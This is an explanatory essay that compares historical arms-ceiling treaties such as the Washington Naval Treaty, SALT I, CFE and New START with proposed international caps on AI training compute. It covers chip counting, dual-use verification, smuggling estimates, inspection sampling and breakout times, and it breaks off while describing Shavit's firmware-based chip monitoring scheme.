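# How capping AI compute differs from counting weapons

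## What does an arms ceiling count, and what would a compute cap count?

An arms ceiling is a numerical limit that states agree to place on a class of weapons, such as the total tonnage of battleships or the number of missile launchers or tanks. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre distinguish these limitation treaties from treaties that ban a weapon and treaties that try to stop the underlying technology from spreading. Compute is the computing power that developers use to build and run AI systems. It comes mainly from specialised chips, and the most capable systems need thousands of them. A compute cap would be an agreed limit on how much compute anyone may gather in one place, use on one system, or own in total.

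Much of the writing on AI governance compares AI to weapons, especially nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear case. Critics of the analogy object that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it is hard to detect, and that private companies rather than governments develop it. Hatz accepts these differences but still finds the comparison useful, partly because learning that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. Drawing such lessons requires knowing exactly what the old treaties did.

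### Four treaties and their numbers

Negotiators of an arms ceiling name the object to be limited (a "treaty-limited item" in arms control), set a number, write rules for how real hardware counts toward that number, and agree on how each side will check the other.

Five naval powers signed a treaty in Washington on 6 February 1922 that limited the tonnage of their capital ships, such as battleships. The treaty, reprinted in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No single capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun above 16 inches. For ships built after the treaty, the copy at the National Library of New Zealand defines a capital ship as any warship other than an aircraft carrier that exceeds 10,000 tons or carries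 a gun above 8 inches. Because a ship weighs more with full fuel tanks, the parties measured tonnage by "standard displacement", which left fuel out.

The parties also listed by name every capital ship that each could keep, eighteen for the United States and ten for Japan, and prescribed how to get rid of the others. Owners had to make a condemned ship unfit for war within six months, including by removing its guns, ammunition and fire-control instruments, and finish scrapping it within eighteen. The treaty had no inspection clause and hardly needed one, since a battleship takes years to build in a yard that foreign attachés can watch. Its weakness was that it set no total limit on warships of up to 10,000 tons with guns of up to 8 inches, and the navies went on to build cruisers right up to both figures.

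Fifty years later the United States and the Soviet Union faced a harder counting problem. The Interim Agreement of 1972, part of the SALT I accords, dealt with long-range nuclear missiles. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* describes two problems the negotiators faced: the two arsenals were so different that equality was hard to define, and each side had to check compliance without access to the other's territory. They settled on counting launchers. A satellite can photograph a silo but not a missile in a shed. According to Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the agreement held the United States to its existing 1,054 silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles and the Soviet Union to its 1,618. For missiles on submarines, the ceilings were 710 launch tubes on 44 modern submarines for the United States and 950 tubes on 62 submarines for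 the Soviet Union.

SALT I was more a freeze than a reduction, and it was temporary. Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I (Interim Agreement)* (2022) gives its term as five years, pending a fuller treaty. Article I, as reproduced in *1972 SALT I* (1972), barred the start of construction of additional *fixed* land-based launchers after 1 July 1972, so it did not cover mobile ones. According to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *SALT 1*, Articles IV and V let both sides modernise and replace the missiles within the limit, including with missiles that carried several warheads each. They left verification to "national technical means", which are satellites, radar and other monitoring that a state carries out alone.

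The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed in November 1990, limited much smaller and more numerous objects. It gave each bloc the same five ceilings for the area between the Atlantic and the Urals: 20,000 battle tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 pieces of artillery, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. No single country could hold more than 13,300 of the tanks. The totals depended heavily on definitions. A battle tank, for instance, was an armoured fighting vehicle of at least 16.5 tonnes unladen with a fully rotating gun of at least 75 millimetres. The counting rules excluded items still in manufacture, in historical collections or awaiting export, and tanks east of the Urals did not count either.

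Satellites could not reliably count tanks in sheds, so the states in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) exchanged detailed lists of what they held and where, and let inspectors into their territory to verify the lists. The first such list is called a baseline declaration, and every later check is compared with it. Russia formally left the treaty in November 2023, and the NATO members then suspended it.

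New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, combined most of these devices. Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* sets out three ceilings for each side:

- 1,550 warheads on deployed missiles and bombers;
- 700 deployed delivery vehicles, meaning intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers;
- 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not.

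The limit of 800 was meant to prevent breakout, a quick move from compliance to a forbidden level before the other side can respond. Spare silos counted toward it because a state with hundreds of them could fill them in a crisis. There was no limit on spare missiles, but each carried a unique identifier and had to stay at specified facilities away from the launchers. Russia also gave 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left its factory at Votkinsk.

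For missiles, the official total included the actual number of warheads. Up to ten times a year, inspectors could visit an operational base, choose one missile at short notice and count its re-entry vehicles, each of which holds one warhead. The hosts could cover the re-entry vehicles to hide their design. Another eight inspections a year were for sites with only non-deployed systems. Each bomber counted as one warhead, although it can carry 16 to 20, because neither side normally keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its aircraft and inspectors would have found nothing to count. Sixty bombers therefore added 60 to the official total but could have carried about a thousand weapons. Both governments knew this when they signed, but they preferred a crude rule they could apply to an accurate one they couldn't check.

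New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had suspended its participation in February 2023, and Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that inspections and data exchanges stopped while both sides said they were still keeping to the numerical limits. In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the central limits for one more year, but the United States did not respond, according to the Arms Control Association. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, which would have ended in August. The American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and issued a declaration with no specific arms reductions and no timetable for negotiations, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*. Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin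 hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) adds that Trump wants a new deal that includes China. Anyone who proposes New START as a model for AI is therefore proposing a treaty that worked for about twelve years and has no successor.

### What a compute cap would count

The basic unit of AI compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Developers build an AI model through a training run, a computation that adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model performs well. The size of a run is the total number of FLOP it uses. Inference is the computation the finished model uses each time it answers a question or carries out a task. Training happens before release, while inference continues for as long as people use the model. The same chips can do both.

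FLOP is often confused with FLOPS. FLOP counts total operations, while FLOPS, with a capital S, measures hardware speed in operations per second. FLOP is like the distance a car travels, and FLOPS is like its speed. A small group of chips can reach any total of FLOP if it runs long enough.

AI chips are processors designed for this arithmetic, and a cluster is a large number of them joined by fast connections so that they can work on one job together. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a data-centre model from 2022) that would give the same performance. This is a counting rule like those in the treaties, and it is rough in the same way. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) explain in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that a cluster's practical performance also depends on how fast its chips move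 data to and from memory and to one another. They still prefer plain FLOP and FLOPS as triggers, because the finer measures are too complex and variable to set a clear threshold.

A cap could apply to one training run, to one cluster, or to the total stock of chips in a country or the world. Three proposals use these options differently. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is a complete draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards superintelligent AI as a probable cause of human extinction. Al Ramiah and colleagues outline a "Compute Pause Button", a set of technical and legal tools that governments could use to halt large training runs.

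| Proposal | One training run | One cluster | Total stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP; regulation above 10²¹ | States report the size and location of large concentrations of chips | No ceiling |
| Scher and colleagues | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP; approval and monitoring from 10²² | More than 16 H100-equivalents only in monitored facilities | Authorities locate existing chips and track new ones |
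| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP, as a figure that regulatory proposals often use | 10²⁰ FLOPS, likewise | Chip registry and production quotas |

The ban at 10²⁴ FLOP is strict. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so both would have been banned. They chose a low threshold because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and they think a threshold that is too high would do far more damage than one that is too low. Their ban applies to new training, so people could keep using existing models. Miotti's draft, by contrast, would have states prohibit possessing and using systems above the threshold, as well as developing them.

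Sixteen H100s, the cluster limit, cost about $500,000 in 2025, which many university departments could afford. An H100 performs roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format. At that precision and 50% utilisation, which Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates, sixteen chips would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the cluster rule protects the ban at that level fairly well. But the same chips would pass 10²² FLOP, the level at which a developer needs approval, in about a week. A small laboratory could therefore break that lower rule on hardware that inspectors would not visit.

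The 10²⁰ FLOPS in the table corresponds to roughly a hundred thousand H100s, which at full speed could complete a 10²⁵ FLOP run in little more than a day. In the regulatory proposals that Al Ramiah and colleagues have in mind, a developer who crosses such a figure faces closer scrutiny but may still carry on, whereas a signatory to the Washington Naval Treaty that built a 36,000-ton battleship after 1922 was in breach.

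What Miotti's draft would count also depends heavily on a definition. It defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, a high-precision format, but developers now do most training arithmetic in 16-bit or 8-bit formats, in which chips run many times faster. Read literally, the draft would leave most of a modern training run uncounted. Including the lower-precision operations would require an exchange rate between formats, much like the one New START negotiators set between bombers and warheads. The draft does provide for revision, with the parties meeting in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold, on the expectation that dangerous systems will need less and less compute.

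A compute cap differs most clearly from the four treaties in what it limits. Battleships, silos and tanks last, so an inspector who misses one this year may find it the next. A training run ends, leaving a file and chips that look no different and are free for other work. A limit on runs is closer to a speed limit than to a limit on the number of cars. It applies identically to everyone, whereas the Washington treaty fixed the *relative* strength of five navies. A state with a hundred times as many chips as its rival could comply with a 10²⁴ FLOP cap and keep its whole advantage in inference.

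The nearest equivalent to an arms ceiling would be a fixed number of chips for each country, but the drafts don't set one. Scher and colleagues considered the more drastic step of decommissioning existing chips and the supply chain behind them, which might extend a state's breakout time to a decade or more. They rejected it so that people could keep the benefits of present-day AI. They therefore count chips for verification. Authorities would find the hardware through supply-chain records, power consumption, challenge inspections and whistleblowers, and inspectors with physical access would then check how it was being used. Production quotas, one of the tools that Al Ramiah and colleagues list, would come closer to a ceiling on stock, but they would not limit the chips that owners already have.

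### Five premises behind a ceiling

Lamberth and Scharre argue that arms control is feasible when states can agree clearly on what they are restraining, can comply, and can verify one another's compliance, and when few parties need to take part. A numerical ceiling meets those conditions most easily when five premises hold: civilians have little demand for the object, it has one recognisable use, the state owns it, it lasts a long time, and the number of objects tracks military strength. No arms treaty fully met all five.

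An arms ceiling does less economic harm when there is little civilian demand for what it limits. Battleships had no civilian market, so the 1922 limits hurt the signatories' navies and shipyards but had little effect on the rest of their economies. Helicopters were closer to a civilian market, and the CFE negotiators capped attack helicopters but not unarmed transport types.

Inspectors don't have to judge intentions when an object has one recognisable use. The naval negotiators already saw that some ships didn't fit this description, because a merchant ship could be turned into a kind of warship by putting guns on its deck. Article XIV of their treaty therefore banned peacetime preparations for arming merchant ships, except for stiffening decks to carry guns of up to 6 inches. Under New START, the United States could remove bombers such as the B-1B from the count by fully converting them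 to conventional missions, so two similar-looking aircraft could have different legal status.

When a state owns the weapons, the government that signs the treaty is the one that must obey it. But private yards also built warships, some for foreign governments, and the Washington treaty had to regulate those yards through the states where they operated. It barred the construction of oversized ships "within the jurisdiction" of any signatory and required each government to report foreign orders.

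A baseline declaration stays useful for years if the weapons it lists have long service lives. The 1922 treaty could list battleships by name because most of them would still be afloat a decade later. Aircraft carriers were too new for the parties to expect the same of them, so they classed every existing carrier as experimental and allowed it to be replaced at any age.

The treaties departed most openly from the fifth premise, that the count tracks strength. SALT I counted a silo once whether its missile carried one warhead or several, and New START counted a bomber with twenty weapons the same as a missile with one. Governments could tolerate these distortions because each could estimate their size from what it knew of the other's missiles and aircraft.

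## Can a ceiling hold on a product that is sold commercially and used everywhere?

Companies buy most of the world's AI chips. They use them to place advertisements, answer searches, run chatbots and rent computing power to other firms, so a limit tight enough to matter would hurt a state's economy. It would also be hard to enforce, because a government that wanted to cheat could claim its chips were for ordinary business use. Arms controllers have faced this problem before with rockets, aircraft and satellites.

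### Why some technologies are easier to limit than others

Almost every weapon has a civilian counterpart, and a technology with both military and civilian uses is called "dual use". *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) gives the fullest account of how dual use affects treaties. It builds on a trade-off between transparency and security that Vaynman had earlier analysed with Andrew Coe. A state that signs an arms agreement must show its rival enough to prove that it isn't cheating, but the same information can help the rival attack. For example, an inspector who comes to count missiles also learns how the base is laid out. If catching cheating requires more access than the state can safely give, there is no deal, even when both sides would be better off with fewer weapons.

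Vaynman and Volpe argue that two properties of a technology make this trade-off easier or harder. The first is distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell the technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on what the object looks like, whether the military and civilian versions are made by the same process, whether armed forces deploy it in recognisable ways, and how fast an owner could convert one version into the other. The harder it is to tell the uses apart, the more monitoring a treaty needs.

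Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. The more integrated the technology, the riskier each inspection is for the inspected country, because inspectors who come to check one item will see much else. Vaynman and Volpe give the example of a treaty on armed drones. To rule out secret production, inspectors would have to visit civilian drone factories, where they could pick up trade secrets and learn which factories to bomb in a war.

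When a technology is widely used and its military uses are hard to distinguish from its civilian ones, a treaty needs inspections too intrusive for the parties to accept. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone".

To test the theory, they listed all 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapons platforms since the industrial revolution. Some changed character over time, so they split these into periods, which gave 29 cases. They rated each case high or low on both properties, then used treaty texts, histories of negotiations and declassified intelligence reports to see whether states reached agreements and what stood in the way.

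| Type of technology | Cases | Examples | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | 2 | Long-range missiles from 1970 | Treaties with several kinds of monitoring |
| Easy to distinguish, many uses | 16 | Warships, armoured vehicles, aircraft | Many treaties, with intelligence monitoring or restricted inspections |
| Hard to distinguish, few uses | 6 | Nuclear technology | Some treaties, with intrusive inspections |
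| Hard to distinguish, many uses | 5 | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites from 1970 | Almost no treaties |

Warships show how a widely used technology can still be easy to limit. Navies and merchants both depended on ships, so inspecting shipyards would have revealed a great deal. But battleships had heavy armour and large guns that freighters lacked, and they were built differently, so intelligence services could check compliance with the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 without entering the yards.

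A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. In the 1960s American officials concluded that they could often find a nuclear plant on their own but could not tell what went on inside. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 therefore relied on inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). States accepted the inspectors partly because nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces. In 1967, for example, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear know-how, but they raised no wider security concerns.

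How easily military and civilian products can be told apart can also change. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on long-range missiles, when Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from a few well-known sites. The Americans dropped their demand for inspections, and SALT I followed.

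Weapons in space became harder to limit as satellites took on more uses. Early satellites did a few recognisable jobs, and American officials thought their own intelligence could verify the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which banned strategic weapons in orbit. During the 1970s, both armed forces and businesses were coming to depend on satellites, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The superpowers tried to limit anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89, and failed each time.

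In the first of these rounds the Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans called the Shuttle civilian, but they struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify that. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, since some systems built for other missions could also attack satellites. It added that inspections might expose too much about American military and commercial activity in space.

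The satellite talks are the best evidence for the dead zone, because the same governments reached agreements on missiles during that period, SALT II in 1979 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987. Bad relations therefore can't fully explain why the satellite talks failed. The rest of the evidence is thinner. Only five cases fall in the dead zone, and Vaynman and Volpe rated them themselves. One of the five, biotechnology, produced a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, although it had major verification problems.

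### Does the dead zone include chips?

Vaynman and Volpe conclude that attempts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges". Their reasoning mostly concerns software. Military and civilian AI systems may look the same from the outside, so an inspector would have to examine their inner workings. States would refuse because similar algorithms may run in other weapons and in commercial products.

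If a treaty capped the total number of AI chips in each country, inspectors would not need to know whether a chip was used for military or commercial work, because both would count. They could check serial numbers without seeing any code. This would remove much of the problem of telling military and commercial uses apart, but only by limiting everyone. A cap on large training runs would not affect most businesses, but inspectors would then have to know what the chips were doing, which is difficult to determine.

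In their online appendix, Vaynman and Volpe class both semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, which would put them in the dead zone. But they leave both out of their 24 technologies, because a chip is a component and a computer is a tool of production. They add that states have had little to gain from limiting such things, so counting the absence of treaties as support would have made the theory look better supported than it was. Their data therefore don't show what would happen if states did want to limit a component in the dead zone.

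The nearest precedent in the appendix is discouraging. After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles restricted arms manufacture in Germany, and Allied inspectors had to enforce the rule in a country where many of the 7,000 factories could make both military and commercial goods. The inspectors were told to separate general machinery from machinery meant specially for war material, such as lathes for gun barrels, but many machines served both purposes. Rhein-Metall made artillery under cover of railway work.

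Chemicals are a more hopeful case. Industry uses them everywhere, but chemical weapons have had only a narrow military role. Negotiators of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention agreed on inspections, after chemical companies pressed for limits on them to protect trade secrets. The convention bans a weapon but does not cap total chemical output, so it is a precedent for inspecting a commercial industry but not for capping one. It will be a poorer guide if armed forces come to rely on AI chips as heavily as companies do, because inspections would then reveal more. In that case, the satellite talks would be the closer parallel.

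"Insurmountable" seems fair for a treaty on military AI software but too strong for a count of chips, though whether anyone could complete that count is a separate question.

### How many chips there are, and who has them

The SALT I negotiators could work from exact numbers of silos, but chip companies don't consistently disclose their sales, so outsiders rely on estimates. The most detailed come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Its *AI Chip Sales* derives them mainly from company revenue, likely prices, analysts' figures and media reports, and gives the totals in H100-equivalents, which compare chips by peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

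Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) credits Google with about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies about 20 million worldwide at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip company Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips worth 2 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of the world stock nine months earlier. If the stock grows 2.5 times during 2026, it will end the year near 50 million.

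Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* traces chips using customs records and estimates of domestic production, and finds that 72% of the compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. This makes a ceiling easier to maintain, because two governments could cover about four-fifths of the stock between them.

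AI compute has many uses, and Epoch AI thinks most of it probably doesn't go to frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. It estimates from OpenAI's disclosed power capacity that the company's compute equals about 1.7 million H100 chips, under a tenth of the world stock at the end of 2025. Google and Meta use compute to choose which ads and posts to show people, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, and both companies credit AI with recent growth in their advertising business. A ceiling on all chips would therefore mostly limit activities that nobody proposes to restrict.

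The share of AI chips outside large data centres is uncertain. Epoch AI has mapped many of the largest sites, but these hold only a minority of the estimated world stock, and the unmapped chips may also be in large buildings. Epoch AI estimates that one Amazon site at New Carlisle, used by the AI company Anthropic, holds roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents. About thirty sites of that size could have housed every AI chip in the world at the end of 2025. If most chips are in such places, inspectors have a manageable job. If a tenth are in university basements and small commercial server rooms, that is 2 million H100-equivalents, and the limit proposed by Scher and colleagues would move any group of more than sixteen chips into a monitored facility.

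The totals are also less certain than they look. Most of Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two, and it has made large corrections. In January 2026 it raised its estimate of the computing power of Google's chips by 36%. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records two more corrections. In March Epoch AI cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, based on Amazon's own disclosures. In April it found that it had counted about a million H100-equivalents too many in its ownership data, around 5% of the world total. That error was about as large as all the computing power that Chinese companies had bought legally or made at home.

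China's compute is the hardest to count. A Federal Reserve note (2026) uses Epoch AI's data on computing clusters and treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the analysts review the available evidence and say they hope the American government secretly keeps a credible estimate of its own.

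A treaty would replace these estimates with declarations, and governments can compel companies to report what they own. But each side would still need an independent figure to check the other's declaration. Satellites supplied that figure for missile silos, while for chips it currently comes from the financial reports of companies that are mostly American.

### Chips that get past export controls

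The United States restricts sales of the most capable AI chips to China, and smugglers evade the rules by sending chips through other countries. This smuggling is the best available evidence of what happens when somebody wants to evade a limit on the number or location of chips.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents reaching China in this way by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of all the compute in China and about 3% of the world stock. Evidence from indictments and investigative reporting alone accounts for nearly 300,000.

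CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Where sellers gave figures, listings averaged about 1,200 chips for complete servers and 400 for separate cards, which implied around 100,000 H100s on offer in December 2024. CNAS warns that this data is patchy and probably unreliable.

Trade statistics offer another check because the exporting and importing countries both record each shipment. In 2024–25, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

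These numbers matter more for verification than for the balance of power. Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could supply the millions of chips China would need to close much of the gap with the American companies. But its low and high estimates differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, nearly twice what the New Carlisle site holds. An inspector who started from public estimates could not tell whether a hidden facility of that size existed.

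A treaty might do better than export controls, since the buyer's government would have agreed to help. Chinese importers and customs officers have no duty to enforce American law, but a treaty could require them to report. The Malaysian case gives some reason for hope, because China's own import records exposed the discrepancy.

### Can anyone withhold compute?

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues against treating chips like bomb material. It argues that a nuclear weapon needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and that suppliers could build a system of control because few others could get these materials, whereas AI has no such ingredient. The commentary says compute comes closest, and acknowledges that one company, TSMC in Taiwan, dominates production of the most advanced chips, that TSMC depends on machines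 from one Dutch company, ASML, and that Nvidia dominates design. But it points to large-scale smuggling, and predicts that Chinese firms will catch up in time because the economic reward is large. It also argues that better algorithms can substitute for hardware, and that developers can copy a finished model without limit.

The contrast with nuclear material is exaggerated. Uranium ore comes from many countries, and states that wanted to enrich it or extract plutonium repeatedly built their own plants. In 1963, American intelligence analysts already described the plutonium route to a bomb as a well-marked trail. Ten states are widely thought to have acquired nuclear weapons. Similarly, each of the five naval powers of 1922 could build its own battleships, so none could have denied them to another.

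Advanced chips come from fewer suppliers than either. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip components tracks three critical inputs: the silicon wafers that carry the processors, the packaging that joins processors to memory, and high-bandwidth memory. TSMC makes the wafers and does the packaging for the leading designers. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% as much by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. The think tank IFP estimated that with no chip exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China.

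Suppliers can withhold compute in bulk, at least for some years, but they can't withhold small amounts. How much that matters depends on the type of cap. A ceiling on each country's total stock could tolerate some leakage, much as the treaty on conventional forces in Europe could have tolerated a few missing tanks. A ban on particular training runs could tolerate far less. Running at half speed, the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents could perform about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year, enough for about 20,000 runs of the size that Scher and colleagues would prohibit.

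The AI Frontiers article is more convincing when it calls the concentration temporary. A treaty that relied on it would have to develop other forms of verification while the concentration lasted. That concentration depends as much on political choices as on technology. In April 2026 Epoch AI reported that Nvidia was preparing to export its H200 chip to China, where tighter controls had earlier halted sales of a weaker chip.

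As long as chip production stays concentrated, inspectors would have a place to start counting. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how inspectors could put instruments on chip-making machines to record output, track purchases of materials, and monitor factory exits around the clock. Each chip would carry a unique identifier, and its owner would report its location. Russia's factory notices under New START were a milder form of the same idea. Baker notes that the leading manufacturers each report fewer than twenty modern chip plants, a small number compared with the roughly 700 nuclear sites the IAEA monitors.

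### What inspections would cost

Inspectors can't look at every chip once chips reach data centres, but they can pick serial numbers at random from the owner's declaration and ask to see those chips. If the owner has moved many of the declared chips to a secret site, the sample will probably include at least one missing chip.

Baker calculated how large the sample must be. For one round of checks a year, the number of chips to examine is

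n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N)

where p is the desired probability of catching a violation, M is the number of chips that the violation requires and N is the total number of chips. Baker set p at 90% and assumed that a serious violation would need between 10,000 and 100,000 chips for a year. For N the assumption was deliberately extreme, 2.5 billion chips. Inspectors would then have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 a year. With the 20 million H100-equivalents of late 2025 as a rough stand-in for N, the formula gives only about 460 to 4,600.

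Baker compared the larger figures with existing nuclear inspections. The IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. It checked 25,000 seals and, by Baker's estimate, examined another 140,000 items when it took inventory at nuclear sites. The world had at most about 1,000 large data centres when Baker wrote, and presumably far fewer had advanced AI chips.

The estimated cost of interruptions is also similar for nuclear plants and AI chips. Baker assumed that inspections shut a nuclear plant for two days a year, which costs about 0.002% of gross world product. For chips, Baker assumed that each check put 100 chips out of use for a day and, to be conservative, that AI chips produced the entire world economy. The loss was 0.006%. Baker warns that these are rough estimates, not robust predictions. They also leave out the cost of building verification features into the chips.

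The share of all chips that inspectors must examine depends heavily on the size of the violation they need to detect. When M is much smaller than N, this share is about 2.3 divided by M. For a violation of 10,000 chips, that is 0.023%. But a run at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit of Scher and colleagues needs only about 32 H100s working for a year at half speed. With M at 32, inspectors would have to examine about 7% of the world's chips every year, and on Baker's assumption about interruptions, the owners would lose about 2% of their computing time. Random sampling is therefore much more burdensome as protection against a small secret project than against a large one, and a strict cap would have to rely on something else, such as continuous monitoring of the chips' activity.

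Sampling has another limit that more checks cannot fix, because inspectors can only draw serial numbers from chips that owners have declared. Nuclear inspections failed this way in Iraq, which ran a secret weapons programme in buildings next to declared sites until its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme. States then gave the IAEA stronger powers to look for undeclared facilities. Baker would use similar tools for AI chips, including satellite images, tips from insiders and challenge inspections of suspicious places, as well as monitoring chip factories.

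Factory monitoring would miss every chip sold before the treaty began, including smuggled ones. If sales kept growing at their current rate, those chips would quickly become a smaller share of the world's compute. Epoch AI notes that the last two years of shipments make up a large majority of the current total. But a ceiling that worked would slow sales, so the unrecorded chips would remain a significant share until they wore out.

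## Can an inspector tell a capped use of a chip from a permitted one?

Inspectors can check a cap on the number of chips by counting them, but to check a cap on the size of training runs, they also have to find out what the chips have been computing.

### Fungible computing time

Time on an AI chip is fungible, meaning that one unit can stand in for another. A cluster can answer customers' questions in the morning, simulate the climate in the afternoon and train a model overnight. The operator switches jobs by loading different software. Even the purpose of a training run is hard to see from outside. Shavit (2023) observes in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data.

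Weapons change roles more slowly than chips. A missile silo has no second use, and converting it would take months of construction visible to satellites. When the United States converted bombers to conventional missions under New START, it had to physically alter the aircraft, and Russian inspectors could examine the changes.

Uranium enrichment is a closer comparison because it serves both power stations and bombs, but an inspector can measure how far uranium has been enriched. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that chips offer nothing similar, because computations leave no physical traces. That is true once a chip has finished its work, but while it is running, a monitor can measure the current it draws and the data it exchanges with other chips. So a monitor has to watch the chips as they run, or make them keep records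 they would not otherwise keep.

### How quickly could an operator finish a forbidden run?

Nuclear inspectors can schedule inspections based on breakout time, the time a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. A similar calculation is possible for compute.

Take a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents and a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, the level above which an American executive order of 2023 temporarily required developers to report training runs. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, the figure that Shavit uses. Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so assume that they achieve a third of that speed:

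10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × ⅓) ≈ 3 million seconds, or about 35 days.

A million chips would reach the cap in about 3.5 days. Amazon's New Carlisle site, with roughly 700,000 chips, would take about five days. Under the stricter limit of 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose, 100,000 chips would reach the cap in about eight hours.

The calculation assumes that one operator already has the chips, that fast connections join them, and that the software and data are ready. Chips scattered over several sites would probably take longer. But the assumed speed, a third of peak, may be too low. With 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, the run would take about 12 days on 100,000 chips and 28 hours on a million. The calculation also gives only the time needed to perform a number of operations. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse note that there is no mature science for predicting what a given amount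 of training will produce, so inspectors can't calculate how long it would take to make a dangerous model, as they can for a bomb.

To discover a prohibited run before it is half finished, the other parties would have to check 100,000 chips at least every 17 days and a million chips at least every 42 hours, because the run could begin just after a check. They would need the remaining time to confirm the finding and respond. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that a system that detects a prohibited run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. Inspectors could visit a site of 100,000 chips every two weeks, but at the largest sites they would need instruments that report continuously.

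### Shavit's scheme

Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed the design that much of the later work starts from. The design has to catch an operator who will break the rules only if they can still appear to comply.

During a training run, each chip holds some of the model's internal numbers, called weights, in its memory. In Shavit's scheme, the chip's built-in software (its firmware) interrupts the work at random moments and copies those weights into storage that the operator controls. It also computes a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the copy. The chip keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or sends it to a server that the inspectors trust.

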